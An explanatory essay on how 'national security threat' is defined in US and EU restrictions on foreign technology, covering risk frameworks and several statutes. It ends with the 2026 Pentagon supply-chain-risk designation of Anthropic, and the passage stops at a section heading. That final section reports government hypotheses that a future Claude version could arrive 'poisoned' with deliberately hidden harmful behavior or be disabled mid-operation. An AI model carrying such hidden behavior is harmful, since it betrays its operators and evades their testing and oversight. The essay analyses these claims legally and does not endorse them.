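# What "National Security Threat" Means in Debates over Foreign-Made Technology

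## What a threat model is and why a restriction needs one

Governments restrict foreign-made technology, from home routers and drones to chips and AI models, on the grounds that it threatens national security. In the United States, a finding that a technology poses such a threat can keep a product off the market, shut a company out of government contracts, or stop a foreign firm from buying an American one. But officials use the term "national security threat" for several harms that arise in different ways and need different remedies, and people on opposite sides of a ban are often arguing about different harms.

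People may call a foreign-made home router a threat for different reasons. The router passes data between a household's devices and the internet, and most of those in American homes are made abroad. Someone who calls it a threat may mean that it opens a path into classified systems, or that a foreign government could use it, along with thousands like it, to sabotage power or telephone networks. They may worry that it collects data on its users, or that its maker could stop supplying routers and parts in a crisis. Or they may object to cheap imports regardless of what the router does, because the imports could ruin domestic makers and leave the country without factories and skills it would want in a war.

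Nearly all of these appeared together in March 2026, when the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), published the finding behind its ban on new models of foreign-made routers. The security agencies responsible for the finding cited intrusions into government and military networks (though not specifically classified ones), disruption of infrastructure, theft of information and dependence on foreign manufacturers. They also asked companies seeking an exemption to provide a plan for moving production to the United States. Any of these concerns could be justified, but each needs its own evidence, and a measure that deals with one may not address the others.

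### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who could do what harm, to what, by what path, and with what result. The actor could be a router's maker, a government that can give the maker orders, or an outside hacker with no tie to either. An actor needs both the capability and the intent to do the harm. The access path is how the actor reaches a system through the product, such as an update channel, a maintenance contract or a hidden circuit. The model also includes the target, the consequence if the attempt works, and an estimate of how likely the whole scenario is.

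In a hypothetical wartime attack, a foreign intelligence service orders a router maker to send a doctored software update to every unit in one region. The routers stop working, and clinics and emergency services that rely on them lose their internet connections for three days. This threat model may be a bad one, but a critic can ask whether the maker is subject to such orders, who signs its updates, and whether emergency services really depend on consumer routers. The bare claim "this router is a threat" is too vague to question in this way.

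The five complaints about the router come out as quite different models:

| Harm | Actor | Path | Target | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to classified systems | Foreign intelligence service | From the router to a device or account with access to secrets | Military and intelligence systems | Loss of secrets or of military control |
| Sabotage | Foreign government or hackers | Malicious update, backdoor or unrepaired flaw | Power, water, telephone networks | Disruption, possibly injury |
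| Data collection | Maker or its government | Traffic and account data | Users | Surveillance, blackmail, theft |
| Cut-off of supply | Maker or its government | Refusal to sell or support | Buyers with no substitute | Shortages, failing equipment |
| Loss of domestic industry | No attacker needed | Price competition | Domestic factories and firms | Less capacity in an emergency |

The last row fits badly because the loss it describes can happen without anyone breaking into anything or wishing the United States harm. The loss can still be real, but reports of hacked routers aren't evidence for or against it.

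It also matters which actor a threat model considers. A backdoor is a way into a product that someone deliberately added and hid from its owner, but an intruder can also get in through an accidental flaw, without any help from the maker. According to The Record's *FCC bans foreign-made routers from US market over 'unacceptable risk'*, the Justice Department said in January 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had used routers from Cisco and Netgear. Both companies are American, and the routers no longer received security patches. In a threat model based on that case, the actor is an outside hacker, the path is unpatched software, and the maker's loyalty is not a factor.

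### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, has the most careful official vocabulary for this. Its regulations define threat as a function of a foreign person's intent and capability to impair national security. Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm. Consequences are the effects that could reasonably follow if the threat actor exploited the vulnerability. The committee must assess all three and have credible evidence of the risk before it imposes conditions on a deal or refers one to the President. "Threat" in these regulations is only one part of risk, so it means something much narrower than "national security threat" does in speeches.

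A common shorthand multiplies the ingredients:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be read as the chance that someone tries, times the chance that the attempt succeeds, times the damage if it does. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a hostile government has a one in ten chance of attempting some act of sabotage over a decade, that the attempt would work one time in five, and that success would cause $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 billion, or $1 billion. If the buyer can make the attempt certain to fail, the expected loss drops to zero, however hostile the government remains. It is also zero if no actor has both the means and the wish to try, or if success would damage nothing of value. Evidence of hostility alone, or of a security hole alone, therefore does not establish a risk.

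Multiplying the factors has limits, partly because a factor is rarely exactly zero. Intent can change in a month while equipment stays in place for ten years, so officials have some reason to worry about an unfriendly actor's capability alone. The factors also depend on each other, since an attacker who sees an easy opening is more likely to try it. And a zero rules out only one particular risk. A router that can never connect to a classified system may still be useful for knocking out a telephone network.

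Blanket rules tend to go wrong in how they treat the consequences of a compromise. In *Broadening the Lens on Supply Chain Security in the Cyber Domain*, Rosenzweig and Waldron (2019) accept that even the slightest chance of compromise may be too great for the nuclear deterrent, but argue that more risk is acceptable for a city's subway system than for the Defense Department's weapons. They would usually judge foreign products by threat, vulnerability, consequence and the cost of mitigation, and keep outright bans for extreme cases.

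### Foreign-made and foreign-controlled

"Foreign" is as ambiguous as "threat." A product is foreign-made if a factory abroad produces it, and foreign-controlled if someone abroad can give orders to its maker. Debates that use these terms often conflate four facts: where the product is made, the brand's nationality, who controls the maker, and who controls the software after the sale.

The router company TP-Link is a useful case because its four answers don't agree. TP-Link says it has made its products for the US market in its own factory in Vietnam since 2018. But even the place of production is in dispute. Texas sued the company in February 2026 and alleges that nearly all the components come from China, according to Bloomberg Government's *TP-Link Sued by Texas in First of Several China Spying Suits* (2026).

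TP-Link began in China and now has its headquarters in Irvine, California. The company says it has split completely from the similarly named firm that serves the mainland Chinese market. It names its chief executive, Jeffrey Chao, and his wife Hillary as sole owners, and says that no government controls the design or production of its devices. Texas alleges a hidden connection to the Chinese government. Ownership papers won't settle that dispute, because a government can pressure a company it does not own. Rosenzweig and Waldron therefore look at the law of a supplier's home country as well as the supplier's record, and point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organizations and individuals to cooperate with intelligence agencies on request. How much that law affects a company with a California headquarters depends on what staff and assets it has within China's reach, and hardly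 at all on where workers assemble its devices.

The fourth fact, and the only one a label on the box can't show, is who controls the software. Whoever can write and approve a router's updates can change what the router does long after an inspector has passed it. This may well be the most important of the four facts for sabotage and spying.

Holt (2026) reported in *TP-Link moves to assemble routers in the US following an import ban* that TP-Link plans to assemble routers in Mississippi from early 2027. The move would bring some manufacturing work to the United States, but by itself it would not change who owns the company or who controls the updates. If Hively (2026) is right in *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*, place of production also does little to distinguish one brand from another.

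US officials clearly distinguish where a device is made from who controls its maker and software. Their March 2026 finding applies to routers produced abroad "regardless of the nationality of the producer", and it extends "production" to include design and development. But the FCC's guidance for companies seeking an exemption has separate questions about every owner with 5 percent or more, the origin of each component, and who is responsible for software updates. Those questions relate to different harms. Place of production matters most for domestic industry, but also for supply, since a foreign government can close a port or a factory. Control of the maker and its software matters most for sabotage and data collection. A buyer can learn very little about any of these harms from the brand's nationality alone.

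### Wolfers and Baldwin on unspecified security

The complaint that "security" means too little until someone specifies it long predates consumer routers. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952) warned that terms like "national security" may let everyone "label whatever policy he favors with an attractive and possibly deceptive name." One of his examples was the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping project that he considered primarily economic but that both sides debated in terms of security. Its defenders emphasized its military value in wartime, while some opponents stressed that an enemy could attack it.

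Wolfers thought the term "national security" marked off a recognizable aim of policy but, "if used without specifications", left too much room for confusion. He defined security objectively as the absence of threats to values a nation has already acquired, and subjectively as the absence of fear for those values. A nation's fear may not match the threat it faces. When France demanded extra guarantees after the First World War, other powers in the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment. But Wolfers also conceded that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively, which makes it hard to put firm numbers into a risk formula. He concluded that a call for security has to specify how much of it the nation should seek and by what means.

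David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, turned this into a set of questions. He reworded the definition as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", which covers damage from earthquakes as well as from enemies, and then asked: security for whom, for which values, how much of it, from what threats, by what means, at what cost, and over what period? Baldwin thought that a meaningful discussion usually needs at least the first four, and that comparing policies also requires specifying the means, cost and period. A threat model covers part of this list by identifying what is in danger and from whom. Someone defending a restriction still has to say how much risk should remain and what the country should give up to reach that level.

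The router finding shows what happens when those answers are missing. It opens with a line from the 2025 National Security Strategy that the United States "must never be dependent on any outside power for core components" necessary to its defense or economy. "Never" answers "how much?" but doesn't help anyone choose, since absolute security is unattainable and every step toward it uses resources. "Defense or economy" is nearly as broad. Baldwin objected to such breadth because once security covers everything a state values, it becomes almost another word for national welfare and no longer separates one goal from another.

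General Jacob Devers, whom Baldwin quotes, held the opposing view that a country which is only half secure is not secure at all. He may be right about a backdoor in a nuclear command system, but applying the same rule to consumer electronics would justify almost any expense.

### Moran's three threats

Theodore Moran (2009), in *Three Threats*, made an early attempt to sort national security threats. He identified three ways a foreign acquisition could endanger the United States: the new owner might withhold supplies or attach conditions to them, sensitive technology might leak abroad, or the deal might give someone a position from which to infiltrate, spy on or sabotage an essential service. He concluded that the vast majority of foreign acquisitions pose no credible threat of any of these kinds.

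The scheme is useful because each danger has its own test. Withholding supply is a credible danger only if a few firms dominate the industry, substitutes are scarce and switching is expensive. Moran's example is the Russian firm Evraz's bid for Oregon Steel, which would have put the company's steel under foreign control, though it would still have been made in the United States. Steel goes into more than 4,000 kinds of military equipment, and a businessman close to the Kremlin controlled the buyer. But Moran found no realistic danger that supply would be withheld, because the top four exporting countries held no more than 40 percent of world steel trade and some thirty countries exported on a large scale.

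The test for leakage is whether the buyer could get the same knowledge elsewhere. Moran thought US objections were legitimate in 1992, when the French state-controlled firm Thomson-CSF tried to buy the missile business of America's LTV, because a few of the business's products had little or no equivalent. He saw no such problem when China's Lenovo bought IBM's personal computer business, because more than a dozen firms were competing with much the same technology. Unlike limits on imports, limits on exporting technology to a rival raise the question of what the rival could do with it, although the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Protecting Critical Supply Chains* (2024) treats the two together.

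A deal can pass two of the tests and leave the third unresolved. In 2007 the investment firm Bain Capital proposed to buy the American network company 3Com, with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei taking 16.5 percent and three of eleven board seats. Moran judged it implausible that a minority owner could dictate 3Com's sales, and found that most of 3Com's technology was already widely available to Chinese users. Analysts disagreed about the risk of infiltration. Some believed that 3Com would know hidden ways into its own security products and that China might learn of them through Huawei. Bain withdrew before anyone had settled the facts.

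Moran concludes that in general, where rivals compete hard and buyers can switch at low cost, there is no genuine security reason to block a deal, however crucial the product. That seems right for denial of supply and for leakage, but less convincing for sabotage. A buyer with twenty alternative suppliers will switch only after learning that something is wrong, and a good backdoor works because the buyer doesn't know about it.

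Moran's scheme also needs some adjustment to fit imports. Buying a finished router gives the seller little American technology, so leakage is mostly not a concern, while "infiltration" has to cover access to classified information, sabotage and data collection. CFIUS now uses a more detailed classification. The Treasury published the committee's risk matrix in July 2026, according to *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues, 2026). The matrix has eight categories, including separate ones for critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, personal data and supply assurance, and sets out the threat, vulnerability and consequence for each. The committee's staff describe the list as illustrative, not exhaustive. Neither these eight categories nor Moran's three include the loss of domestic industry as a harm in its own right. The nearest category, supply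 assurance, concerns a foreign actor with the intent and capability to limit supply, but a factory can close without any such actor because its customers found something cheaper.

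## How laws define the threat

Laws that restrict foreign technology rarely contain a complete threat model. Legislators usually specify some parts and leave the rest to officials, and which parts they specify varies by law. Congress has banned some companies by name without stating in the law what it feared they would do. In another statute, it described what dangerous equipment can do but did not require the maker to be foreign. Whether a router counts as a "threat" therefore depends partly on which law an official applies.

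### Executive Order 13873 and "undue or unacceptable risk"

In May 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over the threat that foreign adversaries would exploit weaknesses in the technology Americans use to process, store and send data. The order lets the Commerce Department block individual deals or attach conditions to them, and Commerce set out the procedure in a regulation, 15 CFR Part 791. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) Rule and Review Process* (2023), the regulation can cover the purchase, import, installation or use of phones, satellite systems, cloud computing, AI and home routers.

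Commerce needs two findings before it can stop a transaction. One is that the technology comes from a supplier that a foreign adversary owns or controls, or that is "subject to the jurisdiction or direction" of one. The order defines a foreign adversary as any foreign government or private party whose conduct has been "significantly adverse" to American security, either over a long period or in serious individual cases. In 2023 Commerce's list consisted of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela. The evidence of bad conduct therefore concerns the government, and a supplier can meet the test simply by being where that government can give it orders. Because the order covers manufacturers as well as designers and sellers, it could also apply to a European brand that has a Chinese company build its routers.

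Commerce's final rule (Federal Register, 2024) only slightly narrowed the definition of who is under a foreign adversary's control. American citizens and permanent residents do not count merely because they live in an adversary's territory or hold a second nationality. But the department declined to exempt American companies' subsidiaries in such countries, because local law might compel them to cooperate.

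The other finding is about risk, and any one of three is enough:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of communications technology in the United States, at any stage from design to maintenance;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- a transaction that "otherwise poses an unacceptable risk" to national security or to the security and safety of Americans.

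The sabotage clause identifies an act and the infrastructure clause sets a level of damage, but the residual clause does neither. It also weakens the limits in the other two, because Commerce can act on harm it expects to fall short of "catastrophic" by finding the risk unacceptable. Commerce will often have to use the residual clause for data collection too, since the more specific clauses don't mention it.

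The regulation fills part of this gap. The Congressional Research Service counted ten criteria that Commerce may use to evaluate a risk, including the type of technology, the nature of the threat and the severity of the potential harm. For apps, a later order added the capacity for espionage and the sensitivity of the data. These criteria come close to a threat model, but Commerce need not address each one. It must consult other agencies. Unless it allows the deal outright, it must also give the parties a written initial determination and 30 days to respond. It can then permit the deal, permit it with conditions or prohibit it, and anyone who violates the decision faces civil or criminal penalties. Commerce can also act against a whole class of transactions, as it did in January 2025 with Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

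### The Secure Networks Act and its circular clause

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2020, or Secure Networks Act, requires the FCC to publish the Covered List, a register of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk. For equipment to be listed under 47 U.S.C. 1601, one of four sources must have determined that it poses "an unacceptable risk" to national security or to the security and safety of Americans. The equipment must also be capable of routing users' traffic or making it visible, letting someone disrupt a provider's network remotely, or "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk".

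The four sources are an interagency body with security expertise, a national security agency such as the FBI, the Commerce Department acting under Executive Order 13873, and Congress's list of companies in Section 889. The FCC must follow their determinations and makes no risk finding of its own. The test does not require the involvement of a foreign adversary, or even a foreign maker. This allowed officials in March 2026 to list routers based on where they are produced, regardless of who owns the company.

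A listing has two main effects. Telecommunications companies may not use FCC-administered federal subsidies to pay for listed equipment. Under the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, the FCC also refuses to authorize new models, which keeps them off the American market. People who already own a listed device may keep using it.

The two specific capabilities belong in a threat model because a device that handles users' traffic could be used for spying, and one that can bring down a network could be used for sabotage. Engineers can check for both. But the traffic test only excludes equipment that doesn't route traffic, such as a steel mast. Every router meets it, whether or not the router is trustworthy.

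The "otherwise" clause causes a worse problem, which is easiest to see if the test is written out:

list the equipment if D and (T or R or O)

Here D is a determination that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk, T is the ability to route or see traffic, R is the ability to cause remote disruption, and O is the ability to pose an unacceptable risk in some other way. Anything that poses an unacceptable risk must do so through T, through R or in some other way. Once officials have made determination D, the part in parentheses is therefore always true, so the capability requirement can never keep anything off the list.

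The act does not define unacceptable risk. Suppose Commerce decides under the residual clause of Executive Order 13873 that a modem "otherwise" poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC must treat that decision as a determination of unacceptable risk, and the modem passes the capability test because it can pose such a risk. The modem then goes on the Covered List, even though the legal tests do not require anyone to identify an attacker, an access path or a consequence.

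A court might read the clause more narrowly. Judges often interpret general words at the end of a list in light of the specific examples before them, so "otherwise" might cover only dangers similar to interception and network disruption. Officials usually give reasons, as they did in the router finding, but the wording doesn't require them to match each reason to the equipment they are listing.

### Section 889 and the use of names

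Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 defines the equipment it covers by naming five Chinese companies. It covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when used for public safety, security at government facilities, surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. The companies' subsidiaries and affiliates are also covered. The Secretary of Defense may add other makers of such equipment reasonably believed to be owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the Chinese government.

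Section 889 bars federal agencies from buying systems in which the listed equipment is an essential part, and from spending grant money on them. It also bars agencies from contracting with companies that use such systems, even if that use is unrelated to the government's work. It does not stop private buyers without federal contracts or grants from buying the equipment.

The ban applies if the equipment comes from Huawei and is an essential part of the system, so a purchasing officer doesn't have to find a flaw in the equipment. This makes the rule easy to follow, but it also makes it hard to say what Huawei could change to get off the list, since the law contains no finding that new evidence could overturn. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, and a federal court in Texas rejected the claim in 2020.

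One exception to the ban, for telecommunications equipment that cannot route or inspect users' traffic, hints at a threat model. Congress reused nearly the same wording two years later in the Secure Networks Act.

Naming companies doesn't settle every argument over scope. When the FCC put Hikvision and Dahua cameras on the Covered List, it had to decide what counted as "critical infrastructure". In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the listing but rejected the FCC's definition as unjustifiably broad. Two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, define "supply chain risk" instead of naming companies.

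### Foreign-investment review

CFIUS must assess threat, vulnerability and consequence separately, so it has to notice differences that a single word like "unacceptable" can hide. If a foreign state-owned fund wanted to buy two American companies, a chain of bakeries and a laboratory that holds soldiers' medical records, the buyer's intent and capability would be the same in both deals, but only the laboratory would give it something to exploit. The committee would have to record that difference before imposing conditions on either purchase.

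The committee's method is careful, but its idea of what it protects is very open-ended. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4565, does not really define national security. It specifies that the term includes homeland security and critical infrastructure, and it lists factors to consider, including the domestic production that national defense will require. In 2022 President Biden directed the committee to consider supply chain resilience, technological leadership and Americans' sensitive data, without needing Congress to amend the statute.

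The committee can negotiate or impose conditions, and the President can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. To do either, he needs credible evidence that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair" national security, which is a low bar, and he must judge that other laws are inadequate. Courts may not review his findings, but in 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. President Obama had ordered the company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon.

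Commerce could apply CFIUS's three-part test to a class of products, but not to every sale. The two bodies work on different scales. As the Congressional Research Service explains, CFIUS might stop a foreign company from buying a stake in an American chipmaker, while Commerce could stop an American company from buying individual chips. CFIUS handles a few hundred deals a year, and the parties supply much of the information. Commerce could not study every sale of a foreign chip in that way, but a ban on a whole class of products affects enough people to justify the work.

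### The European Union's "high-risk suppliers"

The European Union starts from a different legal position, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. When the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act in January 2026, it therefore presented the rules on foreign suppliers as a matter of cybersecurity and the common market. The central term in the text published by the Council of the EU is "non-technical risk", which means the likelihood that a foreign country could influence a supplier in a way that might interrupt a service, compromise a product or leak data. Laboratory tests can't determine how large that risk is, because even a router with no flaws carries it if the maker must obey a hostile government.

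Under the proposal, the Commission could designate an entire country as a source of concern. The draft sets out what it must take into account:

- laws or practices that make companies report security flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them;
- a lack of courts and democratic controls that could correct the problem;
- substantiated information about hacking by groups controlled from the country, together with its failure to cooperate in stopping them;
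- findings from EU risk assessments and from reports by member states or international organizations.

The reporting criterion describes a specific way a government could gain access to devices. A government that learns of a flaw before the devices' owners can repair it has time to break in. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly found flaws to its industry ministry within two days. The criterion about courts is less direct because it concerns whether a company could refuse an order.

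After a country's designation, every supplier established there would be "high-risk", as would any supplier controlled by its government, companies or nationals. A company in Dublin could therefore be "high-risk" because its owner is a national of the designated country. The Commission would examine the supplier's location and ownership, and would not have to show that the supplier had done anything wrong. The coverage of nationals is broader than in Commerce's rule, which exempts American citizens and permanent residents.

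The draft distinguishes more carefully between the places where equipment is used. The Commission would identify "key" assets in critical sectors, based on how essential they are, what damage an incident could do and how few suppliers exist. Before banning high-risk suppliers from those assets, it would have to consider the economic effects and the available alternatives. It could also choose milder measures, such as requiring outside audits or more than one supplier, disabling remote access, or limiting data transfers abroad. The draft therefore covers threat, vulnerability and consequence, but it assesses the threat for a whole country at once.

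Telecommunications would face stricter rules. An annex already lists the key assets, and mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' components from them. A supplier could request an exemption if it gave clear evidence of safeguards that would ensure "the absence of any possible exercise of undue interference", which seems very hard for any company to prove.

Critics attacked the country test from several sides. *Building on shaky foundations*, by the law firm CMS, called the criteria "expressly geopolitical" and the legal basis contentious. China objected at the World Trade Organization in June that non-technical risks were "highly unreasonable and arbitrary factors", according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The European Economic and Social Committee, an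 EU advisory body, accepted the idea of a common framework but insisted on a clear and predictable basis for any measures (EESC, 2026). The committee's complaint seems better than the other two, because a judgment about a government's intent is bound to be political, and leaving politics out would mean leaving out part of the threat. Suppliers and buyers can fairly demand to know how much each criterion counts, and the draft has no weights or thresholds.

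Member states also had doubts, largely about who decides. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from May, records requests for clearer definitions and a clearer method of identifying high-risk suppliers. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had chosen the right legal basis. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reports that at a ministers' meeting on June 9, Spain and Estonia wanted member states to help define the risks, while Sweden favored EU rules because voluntary measures on 5G networks had produced a patchwork. In July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* that governments wanted a bigger role in decisions about both suppliers and countries.

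In late November, Politico reported that the member states had dropped the designation of countries altogether. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), which relayed the report on November 30, attributed the change to fear of Chinese trade retaliation. Huawei and other Chinese makers could still face restrictions. According to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026), regulators would focus on individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. The revision was still a proposal in early December 2026.

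This change could make the test more specific, though the motive was apparently commercial. Under the January draft, the Commission can single out a company only in exceptional circumstances and only if its components pose a significant risk to economic or social activity in at least three member states. If negotiators keep that wording, the Commission will have to make a case about the company itself. They may well loosen it, since the provision was meant as a backup to the country list.

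### Why broad wording has defenders

There is a reasonable case for vague laws, even those with circular clauses, because technology and suppliers change faster than Congress passes statutes. Section 889, enacted in 2018, did not address Chinese chips inside other companies' products. In 2022 Congress passed a provision naming three Chinese chipmakers, but gave federal agencies until December 2027 to comply. An official with a residual clause could have acted much sooner.

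Suppliers can also learn from a closed list how to avoid it. After Huawei sold its Honor phone business in 2020, a ban on Huawei and its affiliates would cover Honor only if officials could show that the two were still connected. Commerce had this kind of problem in mind when companies asked for narrower definitions. Some wanted "dealing in" technology to mean taking part in a financial transaction. Commerce refused, according to the Federal Register, because some antivirus and tax services are free. Under that definition, a hostile supplier could have escaped review by charging nothing. Commerce also left "use" undefined to avoid excluding any dangerous use or misuse.

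However, broad wording can deter lawful business and weaken security. Companies told Commerce that they might avoid lawful deals because they could not tell which ones it would prohibit. Some warned that the undefined phrase "ongoing activities" could discourage software updates. Fewer updates would leave more devices vulnerable to the hackers the rule is meant to stop.

Courts can apply a vague phrase like "reasonable care" because thousands of published decisions have clarified what it means. A phrase like "unacceptable risk" may remain almost as vague after ten years of use, because findings about national security often rest on classified evidence and judges tend to defer to them.

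These arguments support leaving open which technologies, suppliers and harms a law can reach, but they give much less support to letting officials act without identifying the harm in a particular case. CFIUS has an open-ended mandate and still has to set out the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence in each case. Congress could attach the same duty to a residual clause without making the clause easier to evade. Officials would have to write an explanation, though some of it would have to stay classified.

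### The tests side by side

Suppose a new company in Shenzhen starts selling home routers in the United States and Europe. The Commerce Department could treat it as subject to Chinese jurisdiction and would need only a finding of risk to act against it. The March 2026 listing under the Secure Networks Act would already bar the company's new models, as it would those of a Swedish company manufacturing in Sweden, unless officials granted an exemption. Section 889 would apply only if the Secretary of Defense added the company, and CFIUS would have no role until the company tried to invest in an American business. The EU draft could keep the routers out of a power company's key systems, but not out of homes.

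| Law | What it protects | Feared actor | Feared act | What officials must show | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13873 and 15 CFR 791 | Communications technology, critical infrastructure, the digital economy, national security, Americans' safety | Supplier under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction | Sabotage, subversion, catastrophic disruption, or anything else that poses an unacceptable risk | The link to the adversary and an undue or unacceptable risk | Prohibit a deal or class of deals, or impose conditions |
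| Secure Networks Act | National security and Americans' safety, through communications networks | Not specified | Interception, remote disruption, or anything else that poses an unacceptable risk | A determination by one of four sources and a capability that the determination itself implies | Deny subsidies and, under the Secure Equipment Act, refuse to authorize new models |
| Section 889 | Federal agencies and their contractors; federal grants | Five named Chinese companies, and others with ties to the Chinese government | Not specified, apart from an exception for equipment that cannot route or see traffic | That a covered company made the equipment and that it is an essential part of a system | Refuse purchases, contracts and grants |
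| Foreign-investment review | National security, with no closed definition | The foreign buyer or investor | Any action that would impair national security | Credible evidence, with threat, vulnerability and consequence assessed separately | Impose conditions, block the deal or order a sale |
| EU draft, as proposed in January 2026 | Key assets in critical sectors | Supplier exposed to a foreign country's influence | Disruption, compromise of products, leaking of data | A risk from the country and the supplier's tie to it, or a significant risk from one company | Ban or remove components, exclude from public contracts, or require safeguards |

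## The Anthropic case, one supplier under two legal definitions

Anthropic is the American developer of the AI model Claude. On a single day in March 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated it a "supply chain risk" under both procurement statutes that define the term. One federal court later threw out one designation, and another court upheld the other. The Pentagon's case did not rely on foreign ownership or production, so the outcome depended largely on the wording of the two laws.

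### How the dispute began

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026, the terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations.

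In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

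Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3.

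### The two definitions

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
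| To what | A national security system | Information technology and related products that agencies buy |
| With what result | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other degradation of the system | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other manipulation of the product or its data |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review such a designation |
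| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation, 2-1 |

Congress passed the older law out of concern that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

The 2018 law is broader in two ways. It covers more actors because it says "any person," which makes sense even for someone worried only about sabotage, since the saboteur could be a criminal or a disgruntled American employee. It also covers more acts because it uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert." An engineer who adjusts a program manipulates it in an ordinary sense of the word, but nobody would say she subverts it.

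### The August ruling

Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the four-page memorandum giving the Pentagon's rationale for the designation while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The memorandum is dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it felt the military had crossed its "redlines," and that the Pentagon would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party." He cited three signs of rising risk: Anthropic's contract terms, its conduct "through the press," and an occasion when its leadership questioned the use of Claude in military systems.

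The memo's threat model has an actor, a target and a consequence, but no access path. Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could reach a model that the military was already running. According to Anthropic's sworn statements, the model stays unchanged after the company hands it over, and Anthropic cannot open it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Anthropic also stated that each update requires training a new model to replace the old one, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each replacement before anyone deploys it.

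The government offered no evidence to the contrary and said in its filings that real-time access was not its "true concern." Lin therefore did not have to choose between rival experts. Her finding rests on a technical account that the Pentagon did not dispute, although it had strong reason to.

The government then argued that a future version of Claude might arrive "poisoned," with harmful behavior that Anthropic had deliberately added. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests new versions and decides when to deploy them, and that it reported no sign of wrongdoing from its audit of the existing software. It is technically difficult to determine how well tests can find behavior that a developer wants to hide, but the government gave Lin no evidence that its own tests were inadequate.

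Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks. According to the memo, Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin saw no connection between a company's public bargaining position and the conduct the statute describes. She also did not accept that Anthropic's criticism and questions showed it might turn to sabotage if the negotiations failed. Many technology vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update, but Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She reasoned that if this were enough to make a vendor a potential adversary, the definition would no longer restrain the Pentagon at all.

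Lin would probably have ruled for Anthropic even under a broader definition, because she had other grounds. The law requires a reasoned finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and she found only boilerplate. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who held a different post. She also held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand.

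### The September ruling and the dissent

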